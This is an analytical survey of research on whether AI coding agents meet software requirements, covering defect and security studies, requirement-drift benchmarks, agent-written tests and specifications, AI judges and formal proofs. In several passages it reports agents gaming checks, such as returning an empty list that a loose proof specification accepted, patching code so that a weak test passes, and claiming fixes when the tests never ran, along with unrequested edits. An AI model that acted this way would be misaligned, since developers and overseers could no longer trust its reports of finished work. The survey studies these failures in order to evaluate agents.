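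The weak point in Xia and Miller's study is how they identified bug fixes. They relied mainly on file types and words in the commit message, and used a language model for unclear cases. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* applied the same design to other projects and found that the result changed with the classifier. Keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels (0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), while language models scored about 0.7. Xia and Miller's combined method scored 0.94, but on only 100 commits that one of them labelled.

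Other studies don't find extra bug fixes. *Will It Survive?* (2026) concludes that people modify agents' code for much the same reasons as human code, and Sawada and colleagues counted fewer bug fixes in files that agents created.

Researchers can also trace each bug fix back to the commit that last changed the repaired lines, which presumably introduced the bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) used this method and found slightly fewer such bug-introducing commits in agents' pull requests than in humans'.

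Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, report a much bigger advantage for AI. For each bug that a person fixed, they checked who had made the previous commit to the same file. A ratio of 1 would mean that an agent's commits caused bugs in proportion to their number. Claude Code's ratio was 0.33, and the ratios for two other agents were 0.38 and 0.56.

Counting only human fixes makes agents look better than they are, because agents repair many of their own bugs. Suppose agents and people each make half the commits and each cause 50 bugs. If agents fix 25 of their own bugs and people fix the rest, people make 75 fixes, of which 25 trace back to agents. Agents then account for a third of the counted bugs and half the commits, a ratio of 0.67, even though both groups caused the same number of bugs. This rate of self-repair is realistic, since Xia and Miller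 found that agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agents' lines. It would explain part of the agents' advantage, but not a ratio as low as 0.33.

Any difference in ordinary bugs is most likely modest and dependent on the project. Xia and Miller's study is the most careful of those that find more bugs, and even its estimate is only just distinguishable from zero.

### Security weaknesses

The evidence that AI code is worse is somewhat stronger for security. Xia and Miller scanned each commit and found that agents introduced 14 percent more security warnings per line than people, and 51 percent more of the most severe kind. Agents were also 10 percent more likely to add packages with known vulnerabilities, per line of the files that list outside packages. These estimates are much more precise than the one for bug fixes. Mao and colleagues also found twice the rate of high-risk alerts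 in AI-written files, but much of that difference came from JavaScript, and human-written files did far worse in TypeScript.

Google's code is an exception. Tran and colleagues found 6 percent fewer warnings about correctness and safety per line in AI-generated C++, and 29 percent fewer about the kind of memory misuse that often leads to security holes. This may be because Google controls its tools and reviews every change more strictly than most open-source projects do. But if the AI code needed 7 percent more lines to do the same work, it would no longer have fewer correctness and safety warnings per requirement.

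The press cites much more dramatic percentages. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one finding that 45 percent of AI-generated samples failed security tests and another that 12.1 percent of 7,703 AI-credited files on GitHub had a detectable weakness. The 45 percent comes from Veracode, which sells security testing and chose tasks that have both a secure and an insecure solution. This is a useful measure of how often models make a known security mistake, but most programming tasks offer no opportunity for such a mistake. The 12.1 percent comes from real files, but it depends partly on their length, since a longer file has more chances to contain a weakness. Neither figure comes with a comparison to human-written code.

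### Reverts and failures in use

A revert is a commit that undoes an earlier one. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 percent of human commits in the same projects. For OpenHands, another agent, the rates were 1.38 percent for the agent and 1.03 percent for humans. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how often agents' and humans' lines were reverted, but their interval was wide, running from half the human rate to more than three times that rate.

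At Google, the revert rate for AI-generated C++ was about 0.9 times the human rate over the year to April 2026. This is encouraging, since Google can trace which characters an AI wrote and runs the code for billions of people. But AI changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as human changes and drew 1.92 times as many review comments that the author had to resolve before submitting. The low revert rate therefore reflects Google's checks as well as the AI's code, so a team that merges code without reading it shouldn't expect the same result.

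Defects caught before release still take time to fix, but most studies start from commits and so miss them. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined transcripts of Claude writing a whole codebase and found 15 errors that Claude corrected before committing, across about 105 pieces of work. Four were in the program itself and 11 involved its tests. There is no comparable figure for people, because the mistakes they discard are not recorded.

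Counting reverts also misses many defects. If the shop deploys Program A and a developer later adds the missing quotation marks, a real defect has been fixed without a revert. Slow or wasteful code may not be reverted either. The share of computing power used by mostly AI-written functions at Google grew by 31 percent over the year, compared with 25 percent for mostly human-written ones, and the gap in memory use was wider. This added use costs Google money, but it breaks a requirement only if somebody set a limit.

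None of these studies counts outages or other production incidents, so the evidence on failures in use is mostly indirect. Even a reliable failure rate per change would leave out growth in the number of changes, and customers notice how often the software breaks overall. If output triples, as it did at the company that set out to double its pull requests, a constant reversal rate means about three times as many reversals each month.

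## What happens when requirements change during the work?

Most studies of defects compare code with fixed requirements. But customers often change their minds after trying a program, so an agent may edit the same code many times. Requirement drift is a gap between the current requirements and what the code does that widens during this work.

### Three sources of drift

Suppose the shop's bookkeeper asks for semicolons instead of commas in the CSV export. Nobody has made a mistake, but the program no longer does what the shop needs, because the client has changed the requirements and the code has not been updated yet.

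An agent then rewrites the export. The new file has semicolons, but the agent has accidentally dropped the filter, so the file contains every order the shop has ever taken. The agent has also added a column of customers' phone numbers, which nobody requested. It has caused drift in two ways, by breaking an earlier requirement and by adding something of its own.

A test of the bookkeeper's request only checks for semicolons, so the program passes. Rerunning the old tests would reveal the missing filter but probably not the phone numbers, because people rarely write tests to rule out something they never imagined. To find those, someone would have to compare the whole file with an expected one or read the code.

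An agent can add code without drifting from the request. When Patel and colleagues classified agents' edits, they did not count a new helper function as extra if the requested code called it. Drift is harder to judge when the developer asks a question instead of giving an instruction. The grading rules in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) treat "Why is this slow?" as a request for a diagnosis, so an agent that rewrites the function has gone too far. This seems right, since the developer may decide that the code is fast enough.

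### Adding requirements in stages

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureLoop, a benchmark of 61 tasks from 34 codebases. In each task, an agent develops one feature over two to eight stages. In one, the agent adds a menu to Excalidraw, a drawing program, for creating a new shape joined to an existing one by an arrow. In later stages, the agent must make the arrow follow when a user drags either shape, and add blur effects. Earlier requirements still apply, so the agent fails the blur stage if the arrow no longer stays attached to the shapes, even if the blur works.

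Separate AI agents wrote the tests and the reference solutions from the same specification, without seeing each other's work, and people reviewed every task. This makes it less likely that the tests require incidental details of the reference solution.

Twelve models, all released or updated between July and September 2026, attempted each task in three ways. They completed 40.3 percent of tasks when given all the requirements at the start and a single session, 51.6 percent when given the requirements in stages, and 64.1 percent when also given reports of failures. GPT-6 Astra did best each time, reaching 72.1 percent with failure reports. A task counted as complete only if the code met every requirement and the project's original functions still worked.

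Agents that received their requirements in stages got another turn to work on the code with each new request, in the same conversation, and used about 75 percent more tokens. An agent with the full list and the same number of turns might do just as well, so the results don't show that clients should hold back requirements. The benefit of failure reports is also uncertain. In 119 cases, a model failed a task without reports and completed it when they were available, but in 57 of those cases it never received one. Chance differences between runs probably explain those 57.

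The table shows what happened within the runs that allowed failure reports. Each "requirement" is a group of related behaviours.

| What Feng and colleagues counted | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| New requirements that worked after the agent's first response | 717 of 927 | 77.3% |
| New requirements that worked along with all earlier ones | 641 of 927 | 69.1% |
| Failed stages that agents fully repaired within two revisions | 113 of 733 | 15.4% |
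| Previously working requirements that failed a later check | 73 of 642 | 11.4% |

The new requirements in the table depended on information that the client had not yet supplied. Agents had met such a requirement in advance in only 1 of 956 checks, but it would be unfair to blame them for the other 955.

A test of only the latest request would miss the 76 cases that make up the difference between 77.3 and 69.1 percent. In these cases, the new behaviour worked but an earlier requirement was not met, either because the agent had broken the earlier behaviour or because it had never worked.

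The 15.4 percent repair rate depends heavily on a few tasks. Nine TypeScript tasks account for 354 of the 733 failed stages, and agents repaired only 14 of those. On the other tasks, they repaired 26 percent of failed stages. An unrepaired fault also makes every later stage fail, so one bug can count several times. Each failure report described at most two problems, so an agent could fix everything in it and still fail the stage.

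Models differed greatly in how well they preserved working code. GPT-6 Astra's code still met all 57 requirements that Feng and colleagues could recheck, while Grok 4.6's code stopped meeting 13 of 46. In a task based on the chat program NextChat, Grok 4.6 repaired the first stage after a failure report, then introduced a new error while working on the second. The error remained through the last four stages as Grok 4.6 added features such as profiles and themes. The final program met one of its six requirements.

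But such losses were rarely the main reason for failure. When Feng and colleagues looked for the earliest mistake that explained each of the 263 failed runs, they blamed a broken earlier requirement in only 13. More often, the new behaviour was wrong, the program would not build or run, or the agent had written new code without connecting it to the part that people use. In 198 of the failed runs, the agent either had not tested what a user would do or had tested a substitute. For example, a new internal function could pass the agent's test while the live program still used the old function.

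### Reaching the same requirements by different routes

FeatureLoop only ever adds requirements, whereas real clients also replace and withdraw them. Suppose the shop sends three messages about its export:

1. Put quotation marks around every value.
2. Leave out the quotation marks altogether.
3. Bring them back, but only around values that contain a semicolon.

Only the last rule now applies. The agent's code should be as correct as it would have been if the shop had sent that rule alone. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this property specification-path invariance. The two programs can differ in every line, as long as both meet the final requirements.

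Wu and colleagues define the requirements in force after message t as

M(t) = (M(t−1) \ D(t)) ∪ A(t)

where D(t) is the set of requirements that the message withdraws and A(t) is the set it adds. Two histories are equivalent if they end with the same set. An agent can't find this set by obeying every message, because some contradict each other. Nor can it simply obey the latest one, because the shop's request for a header row still applies even if nobody has mentioned it since.

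SpecPath's histories are simpler than the quotation-mark example, since none partly restores a rule. One gives the final requirements directly. Four others repeat the requirements, split them across messages, replace an old rule or cancel a temporary one. Of the two controls, one rewords the direct request and the other pads it with neutral messages. The agent reads the whole history before it starts and always works on a fresh copy of the codebase.

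One task comes from Tracecat, whose code looks up secrets. The program must report an error if a required secret is missing, but return a default value or nothing if the secret is optional. In one history, the client first asks for the old behaviour and then replaces it with these two rules. An agent that had succeeded with the direct request kept the old behaviour and failed.

The experiment covered five tasks and seven models, each in two different agent programs. Agents succeeded 78.8 percent of the time with the direct request and 78.7 percent on average with the four equivalent histories. Wu and colleagues then looked at 100 sets of runs in which an agent had succeeded with the direct request. In 35 of them, the same agent failed with at least one of the four equivalent histories.

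Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that success depends on the route, but chance could produce the same result, because each set gives the agent four more opportunities to fail. If an agent fails 10 percent of the time on requests it can usually handle, it will fail at least one of four in about 34 percent of sets (1 − 0.9⁴). Agents also failed most often, 19 times, on the history that repeats the requirements without changing them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that runs vary by chance. They ran the direct request three times for each agent and task, so comparing those runs would show how much of the 35 percent is ordinary inconsistency.

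On average, agents succeeded 81.1 percent of the time when the client replaced a rule and 80.3 percent when the client cancelled one, so there is no sign that these changes confused them. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because it comes from five tasks and the agents never had to remove code they had already written for an abandoned rule.

### When agents extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to build on their own earlier design decisions. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. An agent writes a program from scratch at the first checkpoint, then extends it at each later one, with no memory of the earlier conversation. The specification describes only the program's external behaviour, so the agent chooses the internal design. In one problem, the agent builds a search tool for Python files and must later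 add support for JavaScript, C++ and other languages. An agent that has written Python-specific rules into every part of the program will have to rewrite much of the code.

None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT 5.5 did best, solving 14.8 percent of the checkpoints. By November 2026, the top score on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard had risen only to 16.3 percent, achieved by GPT-6 Astra.

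The scores are low partly because a program completes a checkpoint only if it passes every test, including those from all earlier checkpoints. GPT 5.5 scores 28.1 percent when only the current checkpoint's tests count, so in nearly half of the cases where its program passed all the new tests, it failed an older one. It scores 66.8 percent on the core tests, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. Most of its other failures therefore involve error handling and less obvious cases that the agent has to infer. Some of those tests may be debatable, and it is hard to tell how demanding the benchmark is without scores for human developers.

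Orlanski and colleagues also measured the quality of the code. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. They give each function a mass,

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

and erosion is the share of the total mass in functions whose cyclomatic complexity exceeds 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have 20 each, so erosion is 160 ÷ 240, or 67 percent. Verbosity is the share of lines that either match one of 137 wasteful patterns or duplicate other code.

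Erosion rose during the work in 77 percent of runs, and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one problem, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight checkpoints. The agent had written a separate pair of nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of one helper for all of them.

This untidy code doesn't appear to explain the failures. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.02) and only a weak one with that checkpoint's cost (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both the pass rate (−0.21) and the cost (0.50). But longer programs may have more requirements to preserve, so this doesn't show that length causes failure.

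Prompting for quality made the code tidier. Orlanski and colleagues tried an "anti-slop" prompt, which lists bad habits to avoid, and a prompt that requires a written plan before any code. These are the results for GPT 5.5:

| | Standard prompt | Anti-slop prompt | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosion | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Verbosity | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoints solved | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

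Across the three models tested, the share of checkpoints solved fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the planning prompt. This is a drop of only five to seven checkpoints per model on average, so it may be partly due to chance. Costs rose by about 12 percent. The code started out cleaner but generally deteriorated at about the same rate, except that GPT 5.4's code improved with the anti-slop prompt. There is no sign that cleaner code helped agents meet more requirements.

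### Unclear requests and unrequested changes

Benchmark requests are usually clearer than those developers write at work. For *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Jahan, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 137 software professionals in Bangladesh in June and interviewed 20 of them in September. When asked where AI tools fail most at meeting requirements, 59.1 percent of respondents chose ambiguous requirements and 53.3 percent chose complex business logic.

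Eleven of the 20 interviewees said that AI sometimes made assumptions instead of asking for clarification. One had asked for subscription tiers, and the AI chose how many there would be and what the free tier would include. This kind of drift is hard to detect because the client never stated a requirement that the code could violate. The client may not notice that the AI has made a business decision until customers complain.

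All 20 interviewees reported changes beyond what they had requested. One had asked for a simple function and received a whole class with unnecessary file operations, which the developer threw away. But the interviewers had asked each person for an example of this, so the answers show that the experience is common among developers but not how often it happens. When survey respondents could suggest any improvement to AI tools, only 6 of 112 mentioned keeping changes within the requested scope.

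One interviewee kept the AI's changes that covered overlooked edge cases and told it to undo the rest. Twelve said they had reversed or corrected unnecessary changes, and nine limited which files or parts of a project the AI could modify. Jahan and colleagues relied on people's own accounts and did not measure whether these precautions worked.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that on coding tasks, agents made unintended changes inside functions in up to 59 percent of cases and created unrequested files in up to 10 percent, often while appearing to complete the task. These are the highest rates observed, so a typical rate would be lower.

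### Do human teams have the same problem?

Human teams also experience drift. Project managers have long called a client's growing list of demands "scope creep" and a developer's unrequested extras "gold plating". Teams run regression tests because people break working code too. To judge AI agents, we need to know whether they do these things more often than people do.

The best comparison concerns unrequested additions. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models wrote for SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE. They split each patch into blocks of changed lines, removed one block at a time and reran the benchmark's tests, counting a block as unneeded if the tests still passed. They did the same with the human developers' patches.

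On SWE-bench Verified, an average of 11 percent of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with 14 percent in a developer's. On DeepSWE, the figures were about 20 and 21 percent. The typical agent patch for SWE-bench Verified changed 2.3 times as many lines as the developer's, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation, which a reviewer may welcome.

A block of code that isn't needed to pass the tests may still serve a requirement they don't cover. Goel and colleagues therefore used an AI to write more checks, and also counted a block as needed if it changed the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch. By this standard, agents did worse than developers by 4.5 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, but the standard favours developers because their own patches define it. Agents and people probably add similar amounts of unneeded code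 on a single task.

Goel and colleagues found that 89 percent of the unneeded blocks from agents that they could probe changed what the program did, for example by making it report an error on some inputs. The study covers only one request at a time, so it can't show whether small additions build up over a long project.

Orlanski and colleagues looked at longer histories by comparing their agents' code with 473 open-source Python projects. Erosion rose in 53 percent of the human projects and 77 percent of the agents' runs, and its average level was twice as high in the agents' code. This fits the evidence that complexity grows in real projects after they adopt AI tools, but the comparison is rough. The agents built small programs from nothing and added a whole feature at every checkpoint, while many of the human projects were mature and a single commit may change very little. The comparison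 also measures the structure of the code, not whether it still met its requirements.

There appears to be no direct comparison of how often agents and human developers lose or break requirements. FeatureLoop would suit such a comparison well, because its tests already check every requirement after each stage. Human developers could work through the same requests, with the same limit of two revisions, and researchers could count how many working features they broke. Without that comparison, the 11.4 percent loss rate shows that agents break working features, but not that they do so more often than people.

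## Can tests, AI judges and proofs reliably check code against a specification?

AI agents wrote FeatureLoop's tests from a specification, and people then reviewed every task. If agents could write such tests reliably without this review, measuring requirement fulfilment would take much less human work. But one faulty check can produce wrong results for every program it grades.

### Correct and complete specifications

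If the only check on a program that sorts a list of numbers is that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

*CodeSpecBench* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification correct if it accepts all valid behaviour and complete if it rejects all invalid behaviour. The table applies four specifications to three possible outputs for the input [5, 3, 3], of which only [3, 3, 5] is right.

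| Specification | [3, 3, 5] | [3, 5] | Empty list | Correct? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Yes | No |
| In order, with the same values | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects | Yes | No |
| Each number larger than the last, with the same values | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | No | No |
| In order, with the same values the same number of times | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Yes | Yes |

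Checks based on an incomplete specification produce false passes, and checks based on an incorrect one produce false failures. Correctness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a specification that accepts everything is correct and one that rejects everything is complete. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) uses different terms, calling a specification "complete" if it accepts what is valid and "sound" if it rejects what is not.

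A model has exploited this kind of gap between a specification and its intended meaning. One task in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) was to write a program that sorts a list and removes duplicates, and to prove that it met a formal specification. The specification said that a number is in the output if and only if it is in the input and appears exactly once in the output. An empty list satisfies this sensible-looking condition, because when a number is left out of the output, both halves of the condition are false. The model's program returned an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it.

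### Executable specifications

Chen and colleagues asked 15 models to turn plain-language descriptions into Python functions that check a program as it runs, with preconditions checking that the input is allowed and postconditions checking that the output is right. The tasks were 2,494 programming puzzles and the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. For each puzzle, the researchers ran the model's specification on about 100 valid cases and 118 invalid ones, including wrong answers from faulty AI-written solutions. A specification passed only if it classified every case correctly.

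GPT-5-mini had the best pass rate on the puzzles, at 47.0 percent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best on the real codebases, at 20.2 percent. When puzzle specifications failed, they were usually too loose. GPT-5-mini's were correct 82.0 percent of the time but complete only 59.7 percent of the time. On the real codebases the pattern reversed, and Claude's specifications were correct in 37.4 percent of tasks and complete in 57.2 percent.

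About half of the errors on the puzzles concerned the type or range of the inputs. On the codebases, a third of Claude's failures came from missing imports or undefined names, and another 19 percent from rules that were too strict. One specification omitted ordinary decimal numbers from its list of the types a function could return.

A specification for the algebra program SymPy was too narrow in a different way. In the reported issue, SymPy raised an error on one equation. The model's postcondition checked the answer to that equation, but for any other equation it required only that a successful result be a set. A patch could satisfy it by treating the reported equation as a special case, even if it got the rest wrong.

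Chen and colleagues argue that strong coding ability does not necessarily reflect a deep understanding of what a program should do, since Claude resolves 77.2 percent of the same issues. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a missing import is little evidence of whether the model understood the issue, and allowing no errors across more than 200 cases is a harsh standard. Claude's puzzle specifications accepted 95 percent of the valid cases and rejected 92 percent of the invalid ones.

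Flawed specifications can also be useful. Fewer than one in five of Qwen3-32B's puzzle specifications passed, but using them to choose among ten candidate solutions gave a correct first choice 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 71.2 percent for a random choice.

### Test suites written from a specification

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) required agents to write a complete test suite for each of 165 open-source applications, using only a specification that was typically about 5,600 words long. The benchmark also includes an average of 74 faulty versions of each application, each made to break one requirement. A good test suite should pass on the original application and catch the faulty versions.

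In a separate experiment, the same models wrote the applications from the same specifications. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's own tests those applications passed.

| Model | Tests that pass on the original | Faulty versions caught | Benchmark tests its own program passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
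| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |

Most of the agents' tests were correct, but the agents wrote too few and missed important combinations of inputs. One specification required a command to accept several file paths, and one faulty version ignored the second path. Opus 5's test supplied two paths and caught the fault, while GPT-5.6 Sol's supplied one and missed it. Sol wrote about 80 percent fewer tests than the benchmark's own suites contain, and Opus 5 wrote about 9 percent fewer.

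Letting agents run the working application did not raise their scores, so vague specifications are unlikely to be the main problem. More reasoning did help, raising the share of faulty versions that Sol caught from 31.3 percent on its lowest reasoning setting to 46.5 percent on its highest.

These scores don't mean that agents' tests would miss half of all ordinary bugs, because many real bugs are easier to notice than the benchmark's faults. Egashira and colleagues refined each fault to affect as little else as possible, and 73 percent of the faults cause only one of the benchmark's tests to fail. The scores also don't show that people would do better, because the benchmark's own suites catch every fault only by design. Still, the faults behind false passes are often this narrow, as in the CSV example, where Program A worked until an address contained a comma.

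The results are a good reason not to rely on an agent's tests of its own work. A program that fails 8 percent of a typical suite of 679 tests fails more than 50 of them. The agent's own tests could easily miss many of these failures, especially where the agent misread the specification and wrote the same mistake into both the program and the test.

### Checks that copy the code

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how often agents' checks reject good code and how often they accept bad code. Each of the 291 tasks gives the agent one requirement, the codebase and an existing implementation. The agent writes general checks and a set of situations in which to run them. The checks must accept the existing implementation and at least one other version that meets the requirement, and reject a version that breaks it. All the faulty versions are false passes, because they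 pass the benchmark's original tests.

None of the four agents got all these verdicts right in more than 63 percent of tasks. Because of false alarms, their scores were 11 to 22 percentage points lower than the rates at which they caught the faulty version.

The agents' most common mistake was basing their checks on the existing code instead of the requirement. To test this, Zhong and colleagues showed them a faulty implementation while still telling them to treat the requirement as the standard. Every agent's score fell by 19 to 31 points because its checks now accepted the fault or rejected the correct code.

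When an agent tests a program it has just written, the only implementation it can look at may be the faulty one. This is a good reason to choose tests from the prompt, as TestJack does.

The false alarms may be less serious than they sound, because the other versions that a check must accept meet the requirement being checked but each break a neighbouring one. Suppose an agent has to check the CSV export's header row, and its check also rejects a version that omits the quotation marks. SpecGuardBench counts this as a false alarm, but the shop would still want to know about the fault.

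### How agents interpret a passing check

An agent can also draw the wrong conclusion from a good check. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) gave two models records of test runs and asked for a verdict, the facts behind it and what the result established. Of 128 responses, 122 gave a verdict, and every verdict was right. But 16 of those 122 responses misreported the facts, and another 11 claimed more than the test had shown. The remaining 95 were sound.

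Gao also had two small open models repair real bugs. In one Django task, a wrapper around the program's output ignored the "flush" command, which sends any waiting text immediately. Qwen3-Coder left the command broken and made the wrapper flush after every write. The test writes text, calls flush, writes again and checks only whether a flush happened at some point. Because every write now triggered a flush, the code passed the test, and the agent reported the issue as fixed.

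The patch also caused a crash with outputs that accept text but have no flush command, although these outputs had worked before. The other model, Devstral Small 2, fixed the command properly. Both patches passed the same tests, so it was impossible to tell from the results which one had done what the issue asked.

In another Django task, an agent's edit stopped the test program from starting, and the agent claimed success although neither of the requested test suites had run. Three other attempts at the same issue hit a similar problem but did not claim a fix. The example shows that agents can make this mistake, but not that it is common. Stronger models probably make it less often, but the same bad patch would pass the weak flush test whichever model wrote it.

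### AI judges

A language model can also read the code, or a log of the agent's work, and compare it with a list of requirements. This is useful for requirements that are hard to test, such as readable code or a limit on which parts of a program the agent may change.

*ANCHOR* (2026), a benchmark of how well coding agents follow sets of instructions, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 480 checklist items. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the items and scored 0.78 on a scale that corrects for chance agreement. The sample deliberately included simple items that a script could check, and agreement was lower on items that tested the harder relations between instructions.

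Small error rates add up when a program has many requirements. If the judge is right 89.4 percent of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will judge all six of the shop's CSV requirements correctly only about half the time (0.894⁶ ≈ 0.51). The judge is much better at comparing agents, because many of its mistakes average out. In *ANCHOR*, its ranking of agents had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking based on human labels.

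In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, three people labelled each of 200 samples of agents' work. AI judges agreed strongly with them on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had left its working environment intact. The judges struggled with the question closest to requirement fulfilment, which was whether the agent had followed its instructions. Answering it meant tracking every action through a long log and judging the combined result.

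AI judges raise false alarms and miss faults. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes systematic overcorrection, in which models that judge code without tests classify correct programs as faulty. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written formal specifications. Requiring two judges to agree reduces false alarms, as it did for Aggarwal and Hu's judges of overspecified tests, but it can let more faults through.

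### What a formal proof covers

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program meets a specification written in logic. A proof about the sorting program can cover every possible list, rather than the single list that a test tries. A separate program, the proof checker, checks each step and rejects any that does not follow, so even an unreliable AI can write the proof.

Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks.

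Fuzz tests feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved that 239 fuzz-test programs exit normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not try them all.

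The guarantee covers only those test programs and the library code they run. It also assumes a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and personal computers use x86 processors. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program compiled for x86. The companies believe it is the first of its kind.

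The 123 libraries can still give wrong answers. Program A could satisfy the same property while splitting every address in the shop's export across two columns, because the split doesn't cause a crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such bugs, which break a program's implicit rules, rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. The proofs cover wrong answers only where a fuzz test contains an assertion about them. For example, a test might compress a file, decompress it and assert that the result matches the original.

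Proofs can cover much more than crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the published standard. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, whose proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires on every input. Such proofs come much closer to showing that a program fulfils its requirements, but they need a precise specification of its behaviour, which most customers never write.

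OpenNET reports that Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of library bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, which reads XML files.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof depends on assumptions about what it doesn't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzz tests of a verified implementation of zlib written in Lean, a language for programs and proofs. The proof assumed that Lean's runtime, the supporting software the program needs to run, worked correctly, but the tests found a memory error in it.

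Some proofs are about a model of the program rather than the program itself, and the model may be wrong. Tolmach and Klaus, whose company sells verification, describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several machines. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the research paper on Etcd's underlying method. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AI systems scored nearly 100 percent for syntax but about 46 percent for matching the real code. Anthropic's library proofs avoid much of this risk because they apply to the compiled program, although they still rely on models of the processor and Linux.

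The formal specification may also require too little. *Spec-Harness* (2026) examined 14,934 specifications that language models and older tools had written and a verifier had accepted. About a quarter gave no useful information about the program, and many others allowed wrong outputs. With the best prompts, 64.4 percent of the accepted specifications were adequate on one benchmark and 42.1 percent on another.

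A precondition that no input can meet is especially easy to overlook. If a specification requires the right output only for lists that are both empty and ten items long, every program satisfies it, because no such list exists. In *Spec-Harness*, the older tool Houdini had the highest rate of accepted specifications, but among those with a postcondition, 90.7 percent had a precondition that ruled out every valid input.

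Running the specification on known examples can expose these faults before anyone relies on a proof. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) uses a task in which a program must sort every third item in a list and leave the others in place. The researchers change a correct output to a wrong one, then ask a model to prove that the specification allows the wrong output. If the model succeeds, the specification is too loose. This method works well when people agree on the examples.

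Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but warns that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. A proof could show that the shop's export separates values with commas and quotes them correctly for every possible order, but the bookkeeper's German spreadsheet would still put each order in a single cell because it expects semicolons.

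## What would an evaluation based on the specification need to include?

The proof about the shop's export did not cover the bookkeeper's German spreadsheet because nobody had put it in the specification. Any evaluation based on a specification has the same weakness, so it has to begin with a good list of requirements.

### Requirements with sources

Each entry on the list should describe one thing that an evaluator can check separately. "The file has a header row and exports in under two seconds" contains two requirements. If the evaluator treats them as one, a program that includes the header but takes three seconds gets the same verdict as a program that meets neither requirement.

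Each requirement also needs a source, or an evaluator could fail a program for breaking a rule nobody asked for. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), which tests how well language models find faults in written requirements, counts a requirement as necessary only if it serves a need, a source or a higher-level requirement. Among possible sources, *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) ranks the task's materials first, then what the benchmark claims to measure, and the evaluator's inference last.

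The requirement for the shop's header row comes from the task materials. If a benchmark's stated purpose is to test whether exports open properly in a spreadsheet, the evaluator could also require quotation marks around addresses that contain commas, even if the request never mentioned them. A rule that the newest orders must come first would be based only on inference, so the evaluator should probably leave it out.

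The list should also include implicit requirements, but with a separate score because people disagree about them more. *WebRISE* (2026), a benchmark of 442 web page tasks, has 2,276 explicit requirements and 2,995 implicit ones. The implicit ones include keeping the parts of a page consistent. For example, a shopping cart's total should fall to zero when the shopper unticks the only item.

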